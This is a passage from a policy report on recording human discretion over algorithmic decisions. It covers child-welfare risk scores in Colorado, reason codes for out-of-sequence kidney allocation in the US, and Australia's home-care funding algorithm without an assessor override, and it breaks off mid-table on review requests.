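The Allegheny studies compare different periods or rely on an accident. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial, which gives firmer evidence on whether a score improves decisions. The trial took place in Larimer County, Colorado, according to the Allegheny department. The tool came from the same group of developers as Allegheny's and also gave a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years.

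The trial's tool had no defaults, and staff did not have to consult it or justify ignoring it. It used less information than Allegheny's tool and left out the current allegation. Staff knew this and were warned in training not to decide on the score alone.

Teams of about five people met each weekday morning to review new reports. A trial from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children, randomly assigned households to two groups. Teams could look up the score for households in one group after reading the allegation aloud, while the screen showed no score for the other group. A household that was reported again stayed in the same group. Teams noted the score in at least 73 percent of cases where it was available.

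Grimon and Mills then linked the children to statewide hospital records, which neither the developers nor the teams had used. Children whose teams could see the score later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions involving injuries than children whose teams could not. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower for them. Across the whole sample, about 30 percent of reports led to an investigation, and access to the score did not change that rate.

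The evidence for these benefits is moderately strong. The result for the index meets the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.046), but the one for injuries narrowly misses it (p = 0.068). The researchers listed the six outcomes in advance but did not say how they would combine them. They found no clear change in further reports or removals, although the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

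Teams with the score were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children than teams without it, but they seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. The children they screened out later had fewer worrying hospital visits than those the other teams screened out, and investigators found injuries more often among the children they screened in. If the county had set a threshold and counted departures from it, the count would not have shown this improvement.

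### Who would gain or lose if staff had less discretion

Grimon and Mills also estimated the effect of a default like Allegheny's by looking at children with the top score of 20 whom teams had screened out. Teams without access to the score had missed some children in serious danger, and the later harm index for these children was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score, the index was only about 0.1 above average. Those teams had already found most of the children whom a mandatory investigation would have protected, so a default would have added many visits for little further benefit.

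They then modelled a rule based only on the score, under which the highest-scoring 30 percent of children would be investigated. Hispanic children and children from low-income families would have faced more investigations than under staff decisions, with no sign of a matching reduction in harm. Even on assumptions that favoured the rule, children's health was no better than when teams used the score, provided the assumed benefit of an investigation was realistic. Discretion thus seems to have spared some families an unnecessary investigation without putting their children at greater risk.

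The score may have corrected a racial bias in the teams' decisions. Without the score, teams were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk scores than other children with such scores. The difference almost disappeared when teams had the score. But the trial included only 170 Black children, some groups in this comparison had fewer than 30 children, and the researchers' preplanned analysis showed a smaller effect that could have been chance. The department's 2024 summary, which uses a 2022 version of the paper, says the racial gap in hospital visits for injuries fell by more than half. In the 2026 version, none of the reductions in health disparities is statistically distinguishable from zero.

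### What the teams wrote down

One member typed notes into a shared document while the team talked, so the notes cover cases where the team agreed with the score as well as cases where it disagreed.

One note lists scores of 8, 2 and 1 for three children and records that the family had used a crisis centre, that there were no marks or bruises, and that the allegation did not meet the criteria for an investigation. The team screened the report out and offered voluntary services. The note shows both the scores and the considerations that outweighed them. Other notes are much less informative. One is a single sentence about a caregiver's arrest for drunk driving with an unrestrained child in the car, and another is a string of fragments and question marks.

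Grimon and Mills used the notes to find out how the score had affected discussions. They first sorted the vocabulary into 131 topics and found that these predicted which teams had seen a score only slightly better than chance. They then counted words linked to the tool's design. Teams with the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, from a base of 59 percent, and about 4 points more likely to use words about time, such as "prior", "new" or "immediate", from a base of 65 percent.

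These differences are small and depend on word lists the researchers chose themselves, but they suggest how a score could help staff who did not follow it. Staff may have spent less effort piecing together a family's history and more on asking what had changed. The benefits for children were concentrated in cases where the notes expressed uncertainty, with a question mark or a word such as "unclear". That pattern would be hard to find if staff started a record only when they overrode a default.

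### What the teams said aloud

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, which capture much more than notes. Douglas County used an earlier tool by the developers of the one in the Larimer trial. It recorded 52 meetings soon after introducing the tool, and 41 recordings were usable. These covered 207 reports, a randomly assigned subset of which went to teams with access to the score. The meetings took place before the pandemic moved them online, and the county has since updated the tool.

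Teams in Douglas County reviewed the family's history and the new report, discussed the case and reached an initial view before they looked up the score. The transcripts therefore record what staff thought before they saw the score.

When the score matched their view, staff said so and moved on, and the researchers never heard anyone question such a score. Scores in the middle of the range frustrated staff, who had to make a yes-or-no decision. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score conflicted with their view, staff usually looked for a fault in the tool.

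They gave three kinds of explanation. Some said the tool gave too much weight to the past. One team, for example, screened out a child with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns. Some thought the tool raised the score too much for particular facts, such as a parent's drinking. Others pointed to circumstances the tool could not take into account, such as a child no longer spending nights with the parent whose record had raised the score.

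Many of these reasons were sensible, but some rested on mistakes. Staff assumed that parents' criminal records affected the score, although this tool did not use them. One caseworker explained a low score by saying that the family's history contained only a drunk-driving charge. The mistake came to light in ordinary conversation, and the agency could have corrected it with better training. An override field might have recorded the same error, but only if the team had departed from a default and someone had typed the explanation.

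Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a member brought up the unexplained cuts again and persuaded the others to reconsider. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uneasy about closing a report of sexual abuse, and the team alerted colleagues who were already reviewing another report about the child. Across all the cases, scores were not significantly associated with decisions.

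This seems to conflict with the Larimer trial, in which access to a score improved children's health. The two findings may be compatible, since the Larimer teams did not follow the score more closely either. But the timing also differed. Larimer teams saw the score before they finished deliberating, so it could direct their attention, while Douglas teams saw it after forming a view, which they mostly defended. Neither study tested the effect of timing directly. If timing explains the difference, asking officials to commit to a view before they see the score shows their independent judgment but reduces what they learn from the algorithm.

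### What an override field leaves out

The three counties kept, or allowed researchers to make, very different records of similar decisions:

| What a reader may want to know | Allegheny: override reason | Larimer: meeting notes | Douglas: transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why staff rejected a default | Yes, in the writer's own words | No defaults to reject | No defaults to reject |
| Why staff agreed with a score | No | Sometimes | Yes, if anyone explained |
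| What staff thought before they saw the score | No | Seldom clear | Yes |
| Whether the score changed anyone's mind | No | Seldom clear | Yes, if anyone said so |
| Whether staff misunderstood the tool | Only if the reason reveals it | Only if the notes mention it | Often |

A transcript can also show pressure that staff are unlikely to write about on a form. One Douglas team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision "because of the score". In Allegheny, researchers learned of similar worries only through confidential interviews, and they omitted even the participants' code numbers from the most sensitive quotations.

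Transcripts cannot capture doubts that nobody voices, and people who know they are being filmed may speak more carefully. Transcripts also take a lot of time to produce and analyze. The Douglas teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, and research assistants had to transcribe and code every discussion by hand. An agency that makes 80 decisions a day could do this only for a sample.

Privacy is another obstacle, because a discussion of one report may include a parent's addiction, a child's account of abuse and a neighbour's suspicions, whether or not any of it is true. The Douglas researchers are not allowed to share the transcripts with anyone outside the project, and their agreement with the county requires them to destroy the data when it ends.

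## US organ allocation: reason codes for skipping patients

When a kidney from a deceased donor becomes available in the United States, a computer uses a fixed rule to rank the patients who could receive it, but the staff who offer the kidney often depart from the ranking. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.6 percent of transplanted kidneys from deceased donors went to patients out of order in 2024. Staff enter a reason code for each patient they skip, so the record covers the patients who were passed over as well as the one who received the kidney. But regulators had no agreed way to count departures until mid-2025, and the method they then chose also counts some cases that are not departures.

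### One kidney's path down the list

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the ranking rules under the oversight of a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). The 55 organ procurement organisations recover organs from donors and offer them to transplant centres. About 90,000 people wait for a kidney each year.

For each donor, the network's software produces a *match run*, a numbered list of eligible patients in order of priority. For kidneys, the order depends mainly on how long patients have waited. It also depends on how hard they are to match because of their antibodies, whether they are children, and how far they are from the donor.

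Yu and colleagues explain the process with the example of a pair of kidneys, to which this paragraph adds invented details. The procurement organisation sends its first offer to the centre treating patient 1, which declines because a blood test shows that the patient's immune system would attack the kidney. The centres treating patients 2 to 29 also decline, and the centre treating patient 30 accepts the left kidney. The organisation continues to offer the right kidney. After the offer for patient 99, that kidney has been on ice for many hours, and staff decide to stop following the list. They telephone a centre known for using kidneys that others refuse. That centre accepts the kidney, which it may give to any of its suitable patients, and chooses patient 150.

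A centre is free to decline a kidney for its patient, so the refusals are not departures. The departure begins at patient 100, where staff enter the first code for a skipped patient. Because that code comes before the right kidney's acceptance, Yu and colleagues would count the right kidney as placed *out of sequence* and the left one as in sequence. The patients between 100 and 149 had no chance to accept, and their doctors may not have known that a kidney was available.

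### Refusal codes and bypass codes

A transplant centre that declines an offer enters a *refusal code*. Federal regulations (42 CFR 121.7(b)(4)) require it to document its reasons and report them to the network, as HRSA (2025) noted in a letter of 13 May. A procurement organisation that skips a patient without making an offer enters a *bypass code*. The network treats five bypass codes as signs of allocation out of sequence, and OPTN (2025) described the weaknesses of each:

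| Code | Label | Intended use | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 861 | Operational – OPO | Transport problems, such as distance or weather | Organisations use it differently, and the written reasons are hard to analyse |
| 862 | Donor medical urgency | Urgent placement of the organ | Same as 861 |
| 863 | Offer not made due to expedited placement attempt | Fast placement, for example when operating-room time is short | Staff sometimes use it where 861 or 862 would fit better |
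| 887 | Not offered – expedited placement | Fast placement through the network's own software | Staff cannot enter it themselves |
| 799 | Other, specify | Anything the other codes do not cover | A catch-all that staff use inconsistently |

Codes 861, 862 and 863 each require a written justification, which the network shares with the centres whose patients lost the offer. On paper this is a strong rule, because the justification supplements the code and goes to centres with a stake in the decision.

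Yu and colleagues found about 15 million skipped offers in the match runs for kidneys transplanted from 2020 to 2024, and about 91 percent carried code 863. The code's label is generic in Brandes's sense, since "expedited placement" is another name for going out of sequence. Readers have to look for the actual reason in the accompanying text.

Staff also have 30 days to close a match run, so they can complete the record long after the decision. OPTN (2025) said in a plan of 31 March that its system therefore lacks reliable times for events around organ recovery. If an organisation cites bad weather, a reviewer cannot tell from the system whether staff considered the weather when they skipped the patient or thought of it three weeks later.

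### Searching the text for departures

According to HRSA, staff used an "other, specify" code in about 10 percent of match runs at the start of 2021 and in more than 30 percent a year later. The figure includes refusals as well as bypasses, so it does not measure departures alone. The network revised its refusal codes in 2021, for only the second time in 25 years. Kidney allocation also changed that year, so the new codes may not explain the increase.

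To count departures, researchers had to search the text staff had typed beside these codes for the terms "expedited", "aggressive", "open offer" and "out of sequence". *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation* used this kind of search and found 122 departures filed under "other" in 2021 and 430 in 2023, when they made up 12 percent of all kidneys placed out of sequence.

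Five procurement organisations accounted for 66 percent of the 2023 total. An analyst who relied on the specific codes would have missed one departure in eight and seriously underestimated the rate at a few organisations. The kidneys filed under "other" were of slightly better quality than those with specific codes, so skipping patients to save these kidneys from going unused was, if anything, harder to justify.

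HRSA told the network to consider this word-search method when it wrote its own definition. But the search misses any departure that staff describe in other words. It also can't identify what Yu and colleagues call "ranked open offers", in which centres enter refusals for every patient above the one who gets the kidney, so the departure looks like a long series of ordinary refusals.

Counting every use of code 799 overstates the number of patients skipped. An organisation that starts a second match run for the same organ may enter 799 for patients whose centres refused the organ in the first run. Excluding these cases requires reading the text entered with the code.

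A fixed list thus made departures countable only when staff chose a specific code, and they could choose "other" instead. Poland's ministry had added a list because typing reasons deterred counsellors. US staff already had a list but increasingly typed something instead. Some may have been hiding departures, but the list also fitted their decisions poorly. OPTN has recommended more codes for operational problems and a way to record decisions with several causes.

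### How common departures became

Yu and colleagues group departures from the kidney allocation sequence into three categories by what happened to the donor's other kidney. The first row below combines all three categories. The other rows cover only donors whose other kidney went to a patient in sequence.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys placed out of sequence | 328 | 789 | 2,089 | 3,489 | 4,595 |
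| Median place on the list where staff first skipped a patient | 393 | 66 | 46 | 27 | 28 |
| Median number of centres that had received an offer by then | 14 | 13 | 13 | 10 | 10 |

Staff thus departed from the list more often and much earlier in it. Across all three groups, the median place at which they first skipped someone fell from 466 in 2020 to 29 in 2024. They skipped patients for kidneys of every quality. *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* reports that 41 percent of the kidneys placed out of sequence from 2020 to 2023 were in the better half of the quality index.

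*AOOS Workgroup Update* (Wilkerson, 2025) reports that the rate of out-of-sequence allocation for all organs together rose from about 1 percent in 2019 to about 18 percent in 2024. Figures for individual organs are harder to find, and *Out-of-Sequence Donor Heart Allocation* (Benkert, Lerman and colleagues, 2025) noted that data on hearts were limited. HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* gives median rates across procurement organisations of 18.5 percent for kidneys, 16.1 percent for livers, 10.7 percent for lungs and 4.9 percent for hearts in the year to November 2025. However, the report is a template for an invented organisation, so these medians may be illustrative too.

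Two changes help explain the increase. In March 2021 the network began to share kidneys across circles with a radius of 250 nautical miles, which made allocation more complicated. At about the same time, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies procurement organisations, began to hold them accountable for how many of their organs are transplanted, so an organisation that follows the list and fails to place a kidney lowers its score.

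### Review after the transplant

The network reviews departures afterwards rather than requiring approval in advance, because a kidney may become unusable while staff wait for permission. In Allegheny County, by contrast, a screener needed a supervisor to override a default.

OPTN (2024) described its review of reason codes in a letter to HRSA dated 13 December. The network's contractor examines the codes in every match run that ended in a transplant. If they do not show that the allocation followed policy, the contractor asks the procurement organisation or centre for an explanation. It then passes the file to the Membership and Professional Standards Committee, which decides whether the reasons fit a purpose that policy permits. The committee reports to the network's board twice a year.

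This review rarely led to action. The letter lists ten notices of non-compliance from the previous five years, for kidneys, livers, hearts and lungs. The last, in November 2023, concerned an organisation that had allocated kidneys under its own "aggressive kidney" scheme. According to Yu and colleagues, organisations placed more than 11,000 kidneys out of sequence between 2020 and 2024.

The review also had gaps. It began only if a patient received the organ, so the committee did not see cases in which staff skipped patients and still failed to place the organ. The network could not easily track first offers that staff made by telephone or text message. The committee worked under the confidentiality rules for medical peer review, so the network did not disclose what it did about particular cases.

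The network also did not tell patients when an organisation had skipped them, or require anyone else to. Their centres could look up every bypass in the software and choose whether to tell them. The written justification goes to someone other than the skipped patient, who has the strongest interest in contesting the bypass. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) described a patient named Marcus who ranked first for a kidney after waiting nearly a decade. The kidney went to a man ranked 3,557 places below him.

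### The directive of February 2025 and the dispute over a definition

On 21 February 2025, HRSA (2025) issued a directive that cited "potentially widespread non-compliance" and gave the network until 31 March to propose remedies. It demanded:

- an audit of "other, specify" codes and an urgent revision of the refusal codes
- a ban on "batched" offers, which go to transplant centres instead of to individual patients
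- a definition of an offer, and rules for how organisations may make one
- a public tool showing how often patients lose organs because of departures.

The directive also addressed 42 CFR 121.7(f), which allows a transplant programme to give an organ to any medically suitable patient if the organ would otherwise go unused. The network had cited this rule as a safeguard that also covered procurement organisations. HRSA replied that the rule applies only to transplant centres, and only when a particular organ would otherwise be wasted, for example because the intended patient turns out to be too ill for surgery. On this reading, a procurement organisation cannot justify a departure by recording that it feared waste, however good its evidence.

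In its plan, the network blamed the system. It argued that the allocation rules could not cope with increasingly complex donors, and that CMS had told procurement organisations that the system's constraints did not excuse failing to place a usable organ. The network estimated that new codes would take 14 to 19 months and new rules on offers 19 to 36 months. In a letter of 30 May, HRSA (2025) criticised the plan's lack of urgency.

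By then the two sides were also working on a definition that would allow them to count departures. In December 2024 the network had defined allocation out of sequence as occurring when an organ is "offered, accepted, and transplanted" in a way that deviates from the match run and is inconsistent with policy. In June 2025 a work group changed the "and" in the quoted phrase to "or". The old wording excluded kidneys that staff offered out of order and then discarded, but these cases are needed to judge whether departures save organs that would otherwise go unused.

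The other part of the definition is harder to apply because it requires that the decision also break policy, a legal question that a reason code cannot settle. For instance, if a donor's family directs a kidney to a relative, the kidney leaves the ranked order with the network's permission.

The work group still proposed to count a case whenever any of the five codes appears, including every use of 799 ("other"). This measure is easy to repeat, but it also counts the harmless uses of "other" that the network had described in March. The work group warned that some of the departures it counted would be justifiable, and asked for clearer policy on which departures are justifiable.

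### Whether departures save organs

Procurement organisations call the practice a "rescue pathway". Their trade body, the Association of Organ Procurement Organizations (AOPO), argues that centres have become too cautious and that following the list to the end would leave more organs unused. AOPO (2025) said in March that 8,570 recovered kidneys went unused in 2023 after more than 26 million offers, or about 3,000 offers per kidney. It also said that centres had declined each rescued kidney more than 200 times on average.

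That average can be consistent with the early departures in the table above, because a few kidneys with thousands of refusals can produce a high average even if staff start skipping patients early for most kidneys. In 2024, staff had begun skipping patients by place 88 on the list for three-quarters of the kidneys they placed out of sequence. AOPO's figure therefore describes some rescues well but not the typical departure.

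HRSA makes the opposite claim, that departures fail to save organs, in *Staying Compliant*, a guide for procurement organisations. It points out that unused organs increased as departures did, and that organisations with more departures also tend to leave more organs unused. This is weak evidence, because an organisation that handles many older or sicker donors will probably have both more departures and more unused organs. The network's plan cites research that found more departures at organisations with more lower-quality kidneys.

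Comparing changes over time is more informative because it removes lasting differences between organisations. Lynch (2025), in *HRSA Feedback on the OPTN's Proposed AOOS Remediation Plan*, quotes a study by Mohan, Yu and colleagues that found no association between the growth in an organisation's departures from 2020 to 2023 and the change in its discards. The comparison would still miss a benefit if the organisations that increased their departures most had also begun to accept more difficult donors.

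Yu and colleagues tried to eliminate the question of kidney quality by studying 4,313 donors who had one kidney allocated in sequence and the other out of sequence. A centre had already accepted one kidney from each of these donors, so the other was presumably usable too.

| Median or share | Kidney placed in sequence | Kidney placed out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's place on the list | 9 | 462 |
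| Hours in cold storage | 19.4 | 24.1 |
| Distance travelled (nautical miles) | 122 | 164 |
| Recipient's years on dialysis, if any | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Recipient had not yet started dialysis | 10% | 17% |
| Recipient had private insurance | 23% | 29% |
| Black recipients | 40% | 32% |
| Female recipients | 43% | 34% |

The second kidney spent longer in storage and travelled further, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that departures speed up placement. The organisation placed it with the centre that had taken the first kidney in only 14 percent of cases, although that centre had shown it would accept an organ from the donor.

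Some of these departures may be defensible. One kidney of a pair may have had an injury or unusual anatomy, which the data do not show. Right kidneys made up 58 percent of those placed out of sequence, which suggests that surgeons did not see left and right kidneys as interchangeable. A centre may also be reluctant to take two risky organs from one donor. These explanations might account for many individual cases, but they do not obviously explain why such departures increased 17-fold in four years.

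### Who receives the organs

The table also supports the critics' complaint that departures pass over people with a better claim. Patients who received organs out of sequence had spent less time on dialysis than those who received them in sequence, and were more likely to have private insurance or a degree. These differences probably arise partly from which centre is chosen and partly from that centre's freedom to choose among its own patients.

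That choice could be defensible if the kidneys went to people in whom they would last longer. Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in patient or kidney survival, whether or not they adjusted for the recipients' characteristics. Departures therefore do not seem to have harmed the people who received these kidneys, but they produced no measurable medical gain to offset the loss to the people skipped.

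The gains also went to relatively few centres. *Out-of-sequence placement* reports that a limited number of them performed a third of the transplants. None of the five codes records why staff telephoned one centre and not another. HRSA's directive says that in November 2024 members of the review committee raised concerns about how many organs one organisation was sending out of sequence to a local centre that had business ties with the organisation's chief executive.

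### From individual reasons to monthly rates

In its August 2025 guide, HRSA told procurement organisations to follow the match run unless they had an approved exception, and said that no exceptions for expedited placement were in force. Organisations had previously had to give a reason for departing from the list, but HRSA's position was now that giving a reason was not enough. The bypass codes remained, and HRSA told staff to use them accurately and only when justified. The network also announced that every use of "other, specify" would require a documented justification.

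On 27 August, HHS (2025), the health department that includes HRSA, launched a public dashboard of "potential" departures. It showed that 15.2 percent of organ allocations in June were out of sequence, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*.

In May, HRSA told the committee to concentrate on patterns because there were too many departures to examine one by one. Yet in July, Lynch, who headed HRSA's transplant branch, rejected the network's proposal to trigger a review when use of code 799 exceeded a threshold, because there should be "no acceptable threshold for non-compliance". HRSA later ended the monthly review of individual cases because, according to its *Notice of Change in Monthly Routine Allocation Review*, the process had not led to meaningful action.

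Each procurement organisation now gets a monthly report instead. HRSA's sample report shows how often the organisation departed from the list, which codes it used, how early it began to skip patients and which hospitals benefited. This could reveal favouritism that would not be visible in a single case. But the underlying data leave out organs that no centre accepted, so they underestimate waste and cannot show how many organs staff failed to rescue. Organisations must still keep full records of every allocation, though nobody routinely reads them.

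On 16 April 2026, the network's board heard that departures had fallen since 2025 (OPTN, 2026). A work group had drafted a definition of an offer that requires an electronic record, which would help with offers by telephone. It had also drafted criteria for kidneys that need faster placement, so that staff could separate them from the standard process and the network could identify real departures more accurately. Some of the group's work was still in development or on hold.

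The fall in departures provides a rough test of the procurement organisations' claim that departures save kidneys from being discarded. If departures had been saving many kidneys, discards should have increased as departures fell. The Kidney Transplant Collaborative (2026), an advocacy group, reported that the discard rate fell in 2025. But deceased donations also fell, and procurement organisations may have recovered fewer of the difficult kidneys that centres tend to refuse. The result counts against the strongest version of the claim, but some departures may still have saved kidneys.

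Procurement organisations remain under pressure because CMS kept its performance grading in a final rule issued on 3 November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization Rule* (2026). CMS dropped a proposed definition of a "medically complex organ" because experts could not agree on one. The definition concerned quality reviews and would not have permitted departures from the list, but the same disagreement will make it hard to specify which kidneys may leave the list early. Procurement organisations object that their grades depend on whether surgeons accept organs, and some have joined lawsuits to stop the closures that could follow, according to Boston 25 News' *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine shows the US organ transplant system's complexity*.

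## Australia: home-care funding without an override

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has determined how much government funding an older Australian receives for care at home. An assessor visits the person and enters the assessment answers, but cannot override the resulting funding level. Unlike US organ regulators, who discouraged departures but kept the codes that record them, Australia barred departures from ongoing home-care levels altogether. The departure rate should therefore be zero even when assessors disagree with the results. Disagreement now appears in review requests and complaints, and perhaps in the answers assessors enter.

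### The assessment and its two algorithms

The Support at Home programme pays for services that help people stay out of residential care. An organisation under contract to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing first assesses each applicant. These contracts are worth 1.5 billion Australian dollars over five years, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*.

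The assessor interviews the person and completes the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire about physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. It includes 11 validated tests of things such as memory or mobility, and the assessor uses the ones that suit the person.

A classification algorithm then works through the answers in three steps, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) described in documents it released under freedom of information law:

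1. It identifies what the person can and cannot do.
2. It considers how well the person's existing help meets those needs.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", complications that set the person apart from others with similar abilities and help.

The result is a refusal of ongoing support, a place in the separate Commonwealth Home Support Program, or one of eight Support at Home levels. Level 1 is worth 10,731 dollars a year and level 8 78,106 dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A one-level error gives a person about 5,300 to 20,000 dollars a year too much or too little.

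The audit office calls the algorithm rules-based, and the same answers always give the same level. An official explained in an email of 19 October 2025 that the Aged Care Rules 2025 spell out the first two steps, while the third uses regression equations, which are formulas fitted to data. The algorithm is therefore more than a simple points table, and the Rules do not contain the equations.

A second algorithm assigns each person a priority category, which affects how long they wait for funding. At the end of June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

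The wait for home-care funding can matter more than the funding level. SBS News reported that John Wilson died in late April 2026, three weeks before his funding came through. While they waited, he and his wife spent 2,000 dollars from their part-pension on a ramp and a rented fall monitor. A power to change only the funding level would not have shortened his wait.

A second official, the assessment delegate, signs off each assessment. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, stressed the role of this "second human being" on 2 July 2026 (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National*, 2026). But the delegate can approve only the level the algorithm assigns, so the sign-off cannot authorise a departure from it. The department's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025) describes classification decisions for ongoing home support as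 automated.

### What the 2023 trial tested

When assessors ask how anyone knows the algorithm is right, the department's prepared answer is that the algorithm is based on more than 22,000 assessments. Those assessments came from a three-month pilot that began in April 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the pilot data for the department, and its findings give little support for removing the human decision-maker.

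Taylor Fry examined whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. It did not review the modelling or assess whether the algorithm would perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker, which was outside its scope. It advised that it would be prudent to run such a system for a time without affecting anyone's funding. It described the department's option to keep a human decision-maker as an important limitation of its opinion.

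The data also had gaps. Fewer than 3 percent of participants completed the scales for incontinence and depression, probably because few met the criteria for them. Assessors rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded them that the tests were important.

The department has since cited a further 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which informed changes to the algorithm, but the number of assessments does not show that funding levels match people's needs. The Hindustan Times article says the best method would be to record what care people need and then check whether the services they receive produce good results. It reports finding no public evidence that anyone had done this for the Australian tool. Experts had instead estimated how much support a given set of answers called for. The article warns that the algorithm may systematically award less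 than experts would, but it does not measure the difference.

Officials told a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its introduction, according to Aged Care Guide. This is consistent with the department's account of the pilot, which tested the questions and gathered data to build an algorithm.

### How assessors lost the override

Departmental guidance from May 2025 allowed assessors to override the tool's result. Lynda Henderson, an aged care consultant in the working group that helped design the tool, expected them to keep that power. According to HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026), the group had intended the tool to take in assessors' notes and adjustments, and Henderson considers the final version a betrayal of that intention.

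The released documents show officials working out the change in the last weeks before the launch. On 14 October 2025, officials circulated points about overrides, noting that section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024 requires classification decisions to follow criteria, methods or procedures set by the Rules. On 19 and 20 October, officials exchanged comments on example scenarios for the guidance. The department has blacked out most of that exchange, some of it as privileged legal advice.

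On 31 October, the day before the new Act took effect, the department issued version 8.1 of its assessment manual. It kept the override for only a few recommendations:

- short-term help, meaning restorative care, end-of-life care and transition care
- residential care, if the assessor is not also recommending ongoing home support.

Assessors could no longer use the override to move somebody from one level to another, such as from level 3 to level 4. They also could not use it for First Nations people. For these assessments, the department advised assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests within the questionnaire.

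The department gave a legal reason. According to its talking points, section 81-10 of the Rules prescribes the criteria for each level and does not allow an ongoing classification that differs from the algorithm's. An assessor who granted level 4 when the algorithm gave level 3 would therefore have acted outside the law. This explains why the manual changed, but not why the government made rules that did not allow for judgement.

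The ban may have been partly an accident of drafting. The department had told assessors for months that they could override the algorithm, and it restricted the power only after checking the guidance against the law. *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, in Orange City Life, reports that Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, later concluded that the department had not understood important parts of its own legal rules, and perhaps still did not. But the talking points also defend the restriction as a way to give people consistent and equitable results. Whether or not the ban was an accident, the minister may have known about it before the programme began. A Change.org petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that the department warned Rae about the lack of an override three days before the launch.

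HelloCare says the override power disappeared without an announcement. The department did prepare an email about the new manual and plan telephone calls to assessment organisations, but both were scheduled for the day before the launch. Providers and consumer advocates had no say, according to Aged Care Guide.

The override button stayed in the software because assessors still needed it for short-term and residential care, and anyone who used it had to give a reason. The department said it would monitor overrides from 1 November and raise any that broke the guidance with assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. It promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. An assessor who used the override to choose level 4 would still have broken the rules, even if they recorded a good clinical reason.

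### Consistency against clinical judgement

The government's main argument is fairness. The department says that people with similar characteristics and needs should receive the same funding, and that aged care money is limited. An assessor who raises one person's level therefore leaves less for others, whom the assessor may never meet. Discretion can also favour applicants whose families argue well. Lipsky described similar favouritism among Boston housing staff.

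Rae also points to the failings of the previous system. In the 4 June 2026 *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), he said that some people had waited ten months just for an assessment while about 4 billion dollars went unspent. Asked in the department's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio Perth* (2026) why there was no human override, he replied that the old assessments had been slow, inaccurate and unfair. Slow assessments and unspent money are good reasons for reform, but neither requires a ban on overrides. Inaccuracy and unfairness are more relevant, though a ban helps only if the algorithm makes fewer serious mistakes than assessors would by overriding it. The government has not published such a comparison.

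Consistent results also depend on assessors recording answers consistently. If two assessors record the same woman's memory differently, the algorithm may give her two different levels, and neither assessor can correct the result directly. The Ombudsman found that the department had not enforced its contractors' quality controls or checked that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*.

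It is also disputed whether money was the real constraint. The MP Rebekha Sharkie told parliament that the government had underspent by $1.4 billion in the previous financial year. Rae blamed providers' limited capacity. If he is right, assigning one person a higher level might still have delayed care for another, because both needed the same scarce staff.

Critics of the ban argue that a trained person can see needs that the questionnaire misses. MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, wants assessors to be able to override results that are "clearly wrong", particularly for people whose condition is deteriorating fast. Their answers may be accurate when given but out of date before the funding arrives. The charity also cites a professional body, the ANZSGM, as saying that the algorithm is not clinically robust.

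Politicians and advisers have compared the tool to Robodebt, an earlier federal scheme that used automated calculations to claim welfare debts, many of which people did not owe. In February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae in parliament whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged care advisory panel, has made the same comparison. The comparison fits the lack of human control better than the calculation, because Robodebt produced debts that were wrong in law, while nobody has established how often the home-care algorithm gives the wrong funding level.

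The government has so far preferred to change the rules for everyone. In the department's *Minister Butler, doorstop* (20 August 2026), Rae mentioned a rapid review of the priority mechanism and an adjustment for motor neurone disease. Such changes preserve consistency, because everyone with the same condition benefits and nobody has to persuade an assessor. But they take time and favour groups with an organisation to campaign for them. A person with an unusual combination of problems may never prompt a change.

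### Review requests

An older person or their registered supporter has 28 days from receiving a classification decision to ask the department to reconsider it. By early June 2026 the department had received 989 requests, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. If the 989 requests cover the seven months since the launch, the monthly rate had risen about tenfold.

The department had finalised 606 of the requests. Aged Care Guide reports these outcomes:

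| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Department affirmed the decision | 92 | 15% |
| Department varied the decision or set it aside | 132 | 22% |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 | 35% |
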